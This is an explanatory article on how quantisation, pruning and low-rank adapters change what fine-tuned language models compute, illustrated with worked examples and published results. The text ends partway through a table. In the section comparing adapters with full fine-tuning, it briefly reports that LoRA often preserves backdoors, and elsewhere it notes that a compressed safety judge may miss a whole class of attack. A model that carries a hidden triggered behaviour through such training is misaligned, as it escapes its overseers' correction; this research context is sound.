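# How compression changes what a fine-tuned language model computes, and how well it generalises

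## What compression does to a fine-tuned model

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Compressing the model means replacing its weights with fewer or less precise ones that produce nearly the same behaviour, usually to save memory. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 326GB in the common 16-bit format. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues noted in *GPTQ* (2022) that no single graphics processor of the time could hold them.

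Many of the models that people compress were trained in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a narrower job, such as solving maths problems or sorting safe outputs from unsafe ones. Compression can disturb the results of both stages. It is natural to compare a compressed model with the reference model, which is the fine-tuned model before compression.

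### A function from text to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities sum to 1 and are called the next-token distribution, so the model is a function that maps text to a distribution. After "The capital of France is", it might give 0.92 to "Paris", 0.03 to "a" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

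Fine-tuning changes this function by changing the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a move from weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ. In supervised fine-tuning, training adjusts ΔΦ to raise the total log-probability of the desired responses, summed over their tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward.

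Fine-tuning can change only a small share of a model's next-token predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, position by position on the same competition maths answers. More than 83% of the next-token distributions barely changed in one version, and more than 98% in the other. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more. When the team replaced a small number of the trained model's token choices with the base model's during generation, accuracy fell to the base model's level. A learned ability can therefore depend on a few token choices, and a compressed copy that agrees with the reference model nearly everywhere may still have lost that ability.

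### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight as one of 2ᵇ permitted values, where b is the number of bits, so 4 bits allow 16 values and 2 bits allow four. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the most widely used scheme in full. In this scheme, the permitted values are evenly spaced. One chooses the step size, called the scale s, then divides each weight by s and rounds to the nearest integer. Clipping replaces any integer outside the range from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1 with the nearer end of that range. Multiplying the resulting integer by s gives the weight the model uses.

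For example, the four weights 0.30, −0.50, 0.10 and 0.90 might be quantised to 2 bits with a scale of 0.4. The permitted integers are −2, −1, 0 and 1, so each quantised weight must be −0.8, −0.4, 0 or 0.4.

| Weight | Divided by 0.4 | Rounded | Clipped | New weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.10 |
| −0.50 | −1.25 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | +0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
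| 0.90 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.50 |

The four weights took 64 bits at 16 bits each. They now take 8 bits, plus the scale, which many weights share in a large model.

Rounding alone moves a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.2 here. Clipping has no such limit, and it causes most of the error in the table. A larger scale avoids clipping but makes the rounding coarser. With s = 0.9, the four weights become 0, −0.9, 0 and 0.9, so the large weight keeps its value and the others become less accurate. The absolute errors in the weights add up to 0.80 under either scale, but the error in the output can differ. Suppose these weights feed one neuron and each input equals 1. The original output is 0.80. It drops to 0.40 under the first scale and to 0 under the second, so the second scale produces twice the output error.

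For this reason, GPTQ (Frantar et al.) tries to keep each layer's outputs on sample text close to the original. It rounds the layer's weights in turn, each time adjusting those not yet rounded to offset the change in output. It compressed 175-billion-parameter models to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours.

### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of a network, such as entire layers. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights, but it fails because, like total weight error, it ignores the size of the inputs each weight multiplies. If a weight of 0.3 multiplies inputs of around 10 while a weight of 0.5 multiplies inputs of around 1, the smaller weight contributes about 3 to the output and the larger one about 0.5. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, which scores each weight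 by its size times the size of its inputs on sample text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output, with no retraining.

Removing half the weights from Meta's LLaMA-7B lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9% with the simple rule and to 54.2% with Wanda. Zero weights speed up the arithmetic only if the hardware can skip them, so some methods also restrict where the zeros fall, for instance by allowing at most two non-zero weights in every four. This restriction lowers Wanda's average further, to 48.5%.

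Pruning generally damages a model more than quantisation does. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) reports that pruning LLaMA-2-7B to half its size reduced accuracy considerably more than quantising it to a quarter. Distillation, another common method, trains a smaller model to imitate the output distributions of a larger one.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task produces another model as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model frozen and learns a small correction to selected weight matrices. For a frozen matrix W₀, Hu and colleagues use

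W = W₀ + BA,

where training adjusts only B and A. Suppose W₀ is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A is 16 × 4096 and B is 4096 × 16. A squeezes the 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers and B expands those into 4,096 outputs. Each has 65,536 entries, so the adapter trains 131,072 numbers, one for every 128 in the original matrix. (In practice a fixed constant also multiplies BA.)

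B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model initially computes the same function as the base model. After training, one can add BA into W₀ and serve an ordinary model with no extra delay, or keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it in when needed. For GPT-3, with rank 4 and only some matrices adapted, the file for each task shrank from 350GB to 35MB. A hundred adapted models would need about 354GB, including the base model, compared with 35TB for a hundred full copies.

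The saving comes from limiting BA to rank 16 or less in this example, so LoRA cannot make some of the corrections that full fine-tuning could.

### What to compress, and what for

One option is to merge the adapter, if there is one, and quantise or prune the whole model. This puts the fine-tuning at particular risk, because the changes it makes to the weights can be much smaller than the steps of the quantisation grid. In the example above, with a scale of 0.4, suppose fine-tuning had moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.4, so the change disappears. If it had moved a weight from 0.19 to 0.21, the quantised weight would jump from 0 to 0.4, twenty times the change that training made. Across millions of weights, these errors may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

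It is also possible to compress only the adapter. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) train an adapter, compress it, load it back into the same frozen base model and measure how much of the improvement remains. Because the base model is unchanged, any loss comes from compressing the adapter. Their results show the same effect as the four-weight example, but at full scale. On grade-school maths problems, at about one bit per adapter value, a code designed to minimise weight error came slightly closer to the original values than plain uniform quantisation (a relative error of 0.54 against 0.56), but it kept only 3% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while uniform quantisation kept 86%.

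The adapter can also stay at full precision while the base model is compressed. *BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes the standard recipe, QLoRA, in which the engineer quantises the base model to 4 bits, then trains a 16-bit adapter on top. Unlike an adapter in a model that is compressed after fine-tuning, this adapter learns its correction against weights that already contain rounding error.

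Finally, one can restrict the update before training starts. LoRA does this mildly. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took it close to the limit with TinyLoRA, which fixes nearly all of the update in advance and leaves a handful of numbers to learn. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Because the update is small from the start, there is no uncompressed original to compare it with. The model can only be compared with a separate one trained under looser limits, and the two may differ for reasons unrelated to the size of the update.

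The familiar reason to compress a model is to make it cheaper to serve, by reducing the memory it occupies and the data that has to move through the processor. For a single model, both are mostly due to the base weights. Adapter size begins to matter when one machine serves thousands of adapters. Park and Lee cut the rank-16 adapter above from 262,144 bytes per matrix to about 16,384 by keeping one bit per value, and estimate that an 80GB processor could then hold 39,000 adapters instead of 2,500.

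Compression is also used to prove guarantees about how a model will perform on new data. A model can have such a guarantee if it fits its training data and has a short description. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first guarantees for large language models that were strong enough to rule anything out. They required extreme compression, and LoRA alone did not shorten the description enough to give one for the next-token error rate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives guarantees for judges, which are models that classify other models' outputs, for example as safe or unsafe.

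Compression can save memory or help prove that a model generalises, and the same reduction can matter for one purpose but not the other. In one configuration that Lamb and colleagues describe, the adapter for an 8-billion-parameter judge shrinks from 576 bits to 80. This saves a negligible amount of memory, but it helps the proof, which counts only the bits needed to describe what training specified. The base model was fixed beforehand and is not counted, so quantising it to 4 bits frees gigabytes without shortening the description. The guarantee of generalisation covers only the compressed copy, so that copy has to be deployed even if memory was never a problem.

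### Risk, empirical risk and the generalisation gap

A guarantee about new data needs a definition of performance on new data. Let h be a model, x an input and z the correct answer, and let the loss ℓ(h(x), z) measure how bad the model's answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss on a fresh example from some fixed distribution D, and the empirical risk is its average loss on a given sample of n examples:

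risk: R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), z)], with (x, z) drawn from D

empirical risk: R̂(h) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), zᵢ)

The generalisation gap is the difference, R(h) − R̂(h).

Suppose we train a safety judge on 1,000 labelled conversations and it then misclassifies 60 of them. Its empirical risk is 6%. If it would misclassify 9% of all future conversations from the same source, its risk is 9%, and the gap between them is 3 percentage points. Such a gap is normal because training adjusted the model to those particular conversations. We can't observe the 9% directly, but we can estimate it from fresh labelled examples or prove an upper limit on it.

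Suppose a compressed copy of the judge misclassifies 70 of the 1,000 conversations in the sample and still misclassifies 9% of new ones. The gap has narrowed to 2 percentage points, but users are no better off. A judge that decides by coin toss has almost no gap, yet its risk is 50%. A small gap is therefore useful only when the empirical risk is also low. Compression tends to narrow the gap but raise the empirical risk, because a coarser model is less able to fit both the accidents of the sample and the task itself.

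Other losses fit the same definitions. For plain text, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) uses the negative base-2 logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token of a document, divided by the number of tokens. The result is an average in bits per token, and it is higher when the model gave the tokens lower probabilities. Whatever the loss, risk refers to one distribution, so a judge with a risk of 9% on customer-service conversations may do far worse on deliberate attacks.

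### Equal scores, different functions

Two models can have the same risk or accuracy and still compute different functions, because both measures are averages. Suppose a reference model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and its compressed copy gets 50 of those wrong but correctly answers 50 that the reference model missed. Both score 80%, but 100 questions have changed between right and wrong, and only 750 questions get a right answer from both. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found such changes, which they call flips, across several compression techniques, models and datasets. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) makes the same objection to accuracy and proposes reporting the share of questions that both models get right, which is 75% in this example.

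A compressed model can score about the same as the original and still compute a different function, so anyone who compresses a fine-tuned model has to find out how much it changed and on which inputs. Even careful compression leaves differences. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was mildly compressed, to 5.70 bits per weight. Given the same text as its 16-bit original, it predicted a different next token at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%). When the compressed model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of its input, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

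A compressed model's good score on one test is also a poor guide to its score on another. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) quantised Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ. The quantised model scored 61.36% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, almost the same as the original's 61.38%. But on MATH-500, which requires several steps of reasoning, it scored 19.8%, down from 30.2%.

Some users can accept a different function as long as average performance holds, but others depend on individual decisions staying the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives the examples of stored outputs that must stay valid and regression tests, which check that a new version of a system behaves like the old one. The problem is more acute for safety judges, because a proof that the risk is at most 9% would hold equally for a judge that misses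 scattered borderline cases and for one that misses every instance of a single kind of attack.

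## Choosing between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

LoRA restricts the weight update to a low rank from the start of training, so it affects which solution training finds as well as how much memory training uses. A LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one can therefore score the same on the target task but behave differently on other tasks.

### What a low rank rules out

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, shows what the restriction does. It writes any matrix W as a sum of simple terms:

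W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the input that lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The u directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the v directions. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, so the first few have the greatest influence on the output. A 4096 × 4096 matrix can have up to 4,096 terms. Its rank is the number of terms whose singular value isn't zero, so a rank-16 adapter can add at most 16 terms.

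Full fine-tuning tends to produce weight updates of much higher rank than low-rank adapters (LoRA) use. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning on multi-step procedures. The effective rank, an estimate of how many terms hold most of a matrix's information, averaged 888 across the updates. The best rank-128 approximation captured only 42.5% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries). LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank and in all three domains the study tested.

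The 42.5% figure is weaker evidence than the test scores because an adapter may find a different update from full fine-tuning that works as well. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 and chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for every setting. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning if it adapted every layer and had enough capacity for the data. Low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. These experiments measured only how well the models learned the new material.

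### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) uses the SVD to compare models that learned the same tasks through LoRA or full fine-tuning. In the fully fine-tuned models, the leading directions closely matched those of the base model. The LoRA models also had leading directions that matched nothing in the base model, which the paper calls intruder dimensions.

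To find intruder directions, one computes the SVD of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, then compares each of the fine-tuned matrix's ten leading u directions with every u direction of the base matrix. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A direction counts as an intruder if its similarity to even the closest base direction is below a threshold, such as 0.5. A model's total is the number of intruders summed over its matrices.

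In a space with many dimensions, a direction can be unlike all the base directions even though together they span the space. This is impossible in two dimensions, where any direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with one of the two axes. But in 4,096 dimensions, a direction can have a similarity of only 1/64, or 0.016, with every axis.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks at ranks from 1 to 64. They also examined existing LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned for maths or code, mostly at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and LLaMA-7B models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Intruders appeared consistently in RoBERTa up to rank 16 and in LLaMA2-7B up to at least rank 256. A maths model at rank 2048 had none, and full fine-tuning produced almost none.

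The likely cause is that LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions. Suppose a base matrix has leading singular values of 10, 6 and 3. A rank-1 update of strength 8, in a direction far from the leading singular vectors, adds a new singular value of roughly 8, which becomes the second largest. If full fine-tuning spreads an update of the same overall size evenly over 400 directions, each has a strength of 8/√400 = 0.4, too small to displace any of the top three.

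Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, turned this idea into a formula. From the singular values of a base matrix alone, they calculate a critical strength θ̄, and they predict an intruder when

γσ₁(BA) > θ̄,

where σ₁(BA) is the adapter's largest singular value and γ is the constant that multiplies the adapter. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices. That sounds better than it is, because using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices does equally well. But the median is available only after training and measurement, and it can't show which matrices are most at risk. Fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models spread their updates over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest was 100 to 200 times below the threshold.

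The share of matrices with intruders also varies greatly between base models. With the same training recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's matrices and 91% of Mistral-7B's.

### What happens when intruders shrink

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking them after training. In each matrix they multiplied the singular value of the top intruder by a factor λ and left the rest alone. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like the model's pretraining data. For LLaMA2-7B models trained on maths, the changes relative to the untouched LoRA model were:

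| λ | Rank 16: accuracy | Rank 16: forgetting | Rank 256: accuracy | Rank 256: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0% | −10.5% | −0.8% | −5.2% |
| 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% | +0.5% | −15.5% |
| 0.5 | −6.6% | −40.4% | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |

At rank 256, shrinking the new directions added by the adapter removed a third of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. At rank 16, it lost 15% of the accuracy, presumably because a small adapter stores more of what it learned in each direction. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring direction inherited from the base model made forgetting worse, so the benefit depends on which large term is shrunk.

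Xie and Alanwar found further evidence in Mistral when they applied a strengthened update only to the matrices that it pushed past their thresholds. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 4.9 to 9,340. An update of equal total size in the other matrices raised it only to 39.

### Does LoRA forget less?

The common belief that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning dates from 2024, when Biderman and colleagues published *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They fine-tuned models on maths and code, and found that LoRA learned less of the new subject but kept more of the old abilities. But when adapters learned more, they generally forgot as much as full fine-tuning did, with some exceptions in code.

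LoRA might therefore have forgotten less only because it had learned less. Shuttleworth and colleagues checked this by comparing RoBERTa models of similar accuracy. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA scored between 86.8% and 87.4%, depending on rank. LoRA still forgot less about the pretraining text, both on MNLI and on the other five tasks.

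The result reversed when one model was trained on all six tasks in turn, with each LoRA adapter merged into the weights before the next was trained. Both methods learned the first task equally well. At every rank, LoRA then lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks lost the most. Each adapter added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated. Anyone who needs several skills from one base model is safer keeping the adapters separate and loading them as required.

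The learning rate can also change which method forgets more. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates and got similar accuracy, but higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. At high rates, LoRA forgot more than their fully fine-tuned model.

The 2024 comparison included only one fully fine-tuned model. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) varied the learning rate for both methods and tested the models at several points during training, using GPT-2-small on three tasks and Llama-2-7B on maths. For every LoRA model in the GPT-2 experiments, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also did better on Llama. Both results required full fine-tuning to use the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as pretraining.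 When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the 2024 result.

With a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning can also learn a little less and forget a lot less. But engineers will see this trade-off only if they measure forgetting. If they tune only for the score on the target task, LoRA will often still forget less than full fine-tuning.

LoRA doesn't always preserve more of a model's correct answers than full fine-tuning, even when both use the same learning rate. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared them this way on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On MedQA, a medical test, full fine-tuning gained 191 correct answers and lost 264, while LoRA gained 193 and lost 286.

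The low rank therefore offers little protection, and the strength of the update in unfamiliar directions seems to matter more. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for Mistral at rank 256, the share of matrices with intruders fell from 91% to 27%, and perplexity rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems, increased from 64.6% to 68.8%. Halving the rate made little difference for Qwen, which already had few intruders.

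### How much rank is enough?

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, fine-tuned two models on general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) and medicine (MedMCQA), at five ranks and with full fine-tuning. Each model took the test for the subject it had trained on:

| Model and test | Before | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 36.95% | 57.39% | 57.24% | 57.20% | 53.03% |
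| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.65% | 65.35% | 71.11% | 70.43% | 56.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 45.45% | 51.90% | 51.44% | 51.67% | 49.62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 31.15% | 65.46% | 66.15% | 65.66% | 60.90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 58.30% | 66.94% | 74.98% | 70.05% | 71.34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MedMCQA | 11.30% | 27.24% | 25.49% | 21.17% | 27.69% |

Rank had little effect on general-knowledge scores, but maths scores were highest at rank 64. Qwen's medical score varied between 21% and 32% across ranks, with no clear trend. The researchers recommend starting with a rank of 32 to 64.

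The table is less convincing as evidence about full fine-tuning, because Rathore and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods. Thinking Machines found across 14 models that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Some of Qwen's improvement is also probably just better formatting. Guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so its 11.30% before training suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form.

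LoRA training on medicine had mixed effects on other subjects. Llama rose from 34.25% to 58.19% on legal questions but fell from 31.20% to 21.04% on MathQA, another set of maths problems. Qwen improved on both. These tests covered only LoRA, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have lowered scores more.

Training even a small adapter on one task can greatly change a model's accuracy on another. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of product reviews was 63.55% before training, 5.85% with an adapter trained on MNLI, and 83.90% with one trained on toxicity detection.

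Raising an adapter's rank doesn't always improve performance on unfamiliar inputs. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), the out-of-distribution score stayed at about 41.4 for ranks 16, 32 and 64, then dropped to 38.9 at rank 128. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping found in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that updates often occupy far fewer dimensions than their nominal rank allows.

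### LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because A and B have to match the width of every matrix. LoRA-XS avoids this by taking its directions from the base model:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

Here U, Σ and V hold the r leading terms of W's SVD and stay frozen. Training adjusts only R, which has r × r entries. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 256 numbers, compared with 131,072 for standard LoRA. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts 196 adapted matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, so LoRA-XS trains 196 numbers at rank 1 and about 200,000 at rank 32.

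This design also limits intruders. LoRA-XS can only recombine the r leading directions of the base matrix, so any new direction is a mixture of them and has a cosine similarity of at least 1/√r with one of them. At rank 2 that minimum is 0.71, well above the 0.5 threshold. Xie and Alanwar likewise found no intruders, at any strength, when they aligned artificial updates with the leading directions. The model could still forget, because changing the directions it relies on most could do harm in other ways.

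TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues introduced, shrinks R further by building it from fixed random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Training adjusts only the short vector v. Several weight matrices can share the same v, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter. In the main experiments, the frozen directions have rank 2.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on difficult maths problems with reinforcement learning and averaged its scores on six maths tests:

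| Numbers trained | Average score | Share of full fine-tuning's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The first and last rows come from an earlier study, so the shares are approximate. The measured gain also depends on the starting score. In the well-known result, training 13 numbers raises GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91%. In the six-test comparison, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15.

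How well the method works also depends on the base model. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K, and a Llama model of similar size averaged 60%. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen in some of its maths experiments because Qwen's pretraining data is known to have improved its maths, which makes it hard to tell what fine-tuning adds.

Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to perform as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training pushes a model to imitate every token of an example, including details that don't matter, whereas a reward indicates only whether the answer was right. Thinking Machines roughly estimates that, at one bit per answer, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, which a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters can easily store.

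### Intrinsic dimension

How can so few numbers be enough? One explanation is that fine-tuning problems have a low intrinsic dimension. To measure it, one freezes the base weights θ₀, chooses a fixed random matrix P and trains only a short vector z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z at which the model reaches a set share of full performance, usually 90%. Shuttleworth and colleagues trace the measure to Li and colleagues (2018) and its use for language models to Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021).

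In three dimensions, if the good solutions form a line, almost any plane will cross it, so a search over the two coordinates of a plane will find a solution. If they form a plane, almost any line will cross it, so one coordinate is enough. The more solutions there are, the fewer coordinates the search needs. A large pretrained model may have a vast number of good solutions close to its starting point, which would fit Morris and colleagues' finding that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance.

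Intrinsic dimension differs from rank. Even if z has a single entry, Pz can change every weight in the model and have full rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes LoRA as based on the hypothesis that updates have a low "intrinsic rank", but a low intrinsic dimension doesn't prove this. A low intrinsic dimension is also compatible with the effective rank of 888 above, because full fine-tuning can settle on a complicated solution even when simpler ones exist.

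A tiny adapter cannot teach a model much that is new. An adapter made of thirteen 16-bit numbers holds 208 bits, the size of 26 characters of plain text. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the base model and that training mainly changed the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

### What each size offers

For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the main options are:

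| Method | Numbers trained | Size at 16 bits | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 15GB | Most capacity; almost no intruders | A full copy per task; most training memory |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 700 million | 1.4GB | Room for larger datasets | Intruders in some base models |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 44 million | 88MB | Many adapters per machine | Falls behind sooner on large datasets |
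| LoRA-XS, rank 32 | 200,000 | 0.4MB | Most of the gain on maths with reinforcement learning | Little evidence outside maths |
| TinyLoRA | 13 | 26 bytes | A very short description | Weak with supervised training; depends heavily on the base model |

Full fine-tuning makes most sense for large datasets, complicated procedures, or a series of tasks that must all end up in one set of weights. For a single, modest task, LoRA on all layers is usually the better choice, and each training pass needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning.

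LoRA needs more careful tuning than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, and full fine-tuning scored 84.63% against LoRA's 82.57%. Both learning rates were four times too high. This lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so poor tuning could account for the whole gap. The problem is common in this literature. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) surveyed 64 papers on LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate.

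Keeping more of the base model is also a drawback if the base model is flawed. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that LoRA often preserves backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), while full fine-tuning is more likely to erase them.

The smallest adapters are most useful for proving guarantees about how well a fine-tuned model generalises. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because standard LoRA doesn't compress the update enough for the paper's proofs.

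## Measuring how far the outputs moved

To compare a compressed model with its reference, researchers run both on the same text and compare their next-token distributions at every position. The text is usually the reference model's answers to a set of prompts, generated by always choosing the most probable token. Under teacher forcing, the compressed model predicts each token from the prompt and the reference's preceding tokens, never from its own, so a difference at one position comes from compression and not from an earlier difference in the text.

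### KL divergence, total variation and token flips

Let p be the reference model's distribution at one position, q the compressed model's, and v any token in the vocabulary. The main statistics are:

KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

token flip: 1 if p and q have different most probable tokens, otherwise 0

The mean KL, the mean total variation and the token flip rate are averages over all positions. KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. KL has no upper limit, and it becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to a token that p makes likely. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other.

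Here are two examples with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| | Close call | Confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Compressed model | 0.43, 0.47, 0.10 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.03 |
| Total variation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence | 0.011 nats | 0.024 nats |
| Token flip | Yes | No |

In both columns, compression moves 0.07 of probability from the top token to the runner-up, so the total variation is ½ × (0.07 + 0.07) = 0.07. For the close call, KL is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.43) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.47) = 0.0754 − 0.0645, or about 0.011. For the confident prediction, it is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.83) + 0.07 × ln(0.07/0.14) = 0.0729 − 0.0485, or about 0.024. KL is about twice as high for the confident prediction, even though the model's choice stayed the same, because KL depends on ratios and the runner-up's probability doubled.

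Whether the token flips depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities. The top token's probability can fall by at most the total variation, and another token's can rise by at most the same amount, so a flip requires a total variation of at least half the margin. Felicio proves this for a vocabulary of any size. The close call has a margin of 0.10, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.05, and it flips with a total variation of 0.07. The confident prediction has a margin of 0.83, so a flip would require at least 0.415.

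Jensen–Shannon divergence is a bounded relative of KL. It compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ × KL(p‖m) + ½ × KL(q‖m)

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. It is about 0.004 for the close call and 0.010 for the confident prediction, so it ranks them in the same order as KL.

When two models sample tokens at random, 1 − total variation (TV) is the highest rate at which they could pick the same token if their random choices were coordinated as well as possible. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports a rate of 0.938 for a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.994 for a copy at 5.59 bits per weight.

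### Answer flips

Token flips need only two models and some text. Answer flips also need questions with known answers. Dutta and colleagues introduced them as a measure of compression in 2024, using Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They tested six quantisation schemes, drawn from GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and the bitsandbytes library, at 8 or 4 bits. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, four of the schemes gave these results (change in accuracy in percentage points, then the share of all answers that flipped):

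| Model | Original accuracy | GPTQ, 8-bit | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.21% | +0.08 / 0.60% | −0.30 / 4.15% | −0.58 / 8.26% | −1.51 / 10.65% |
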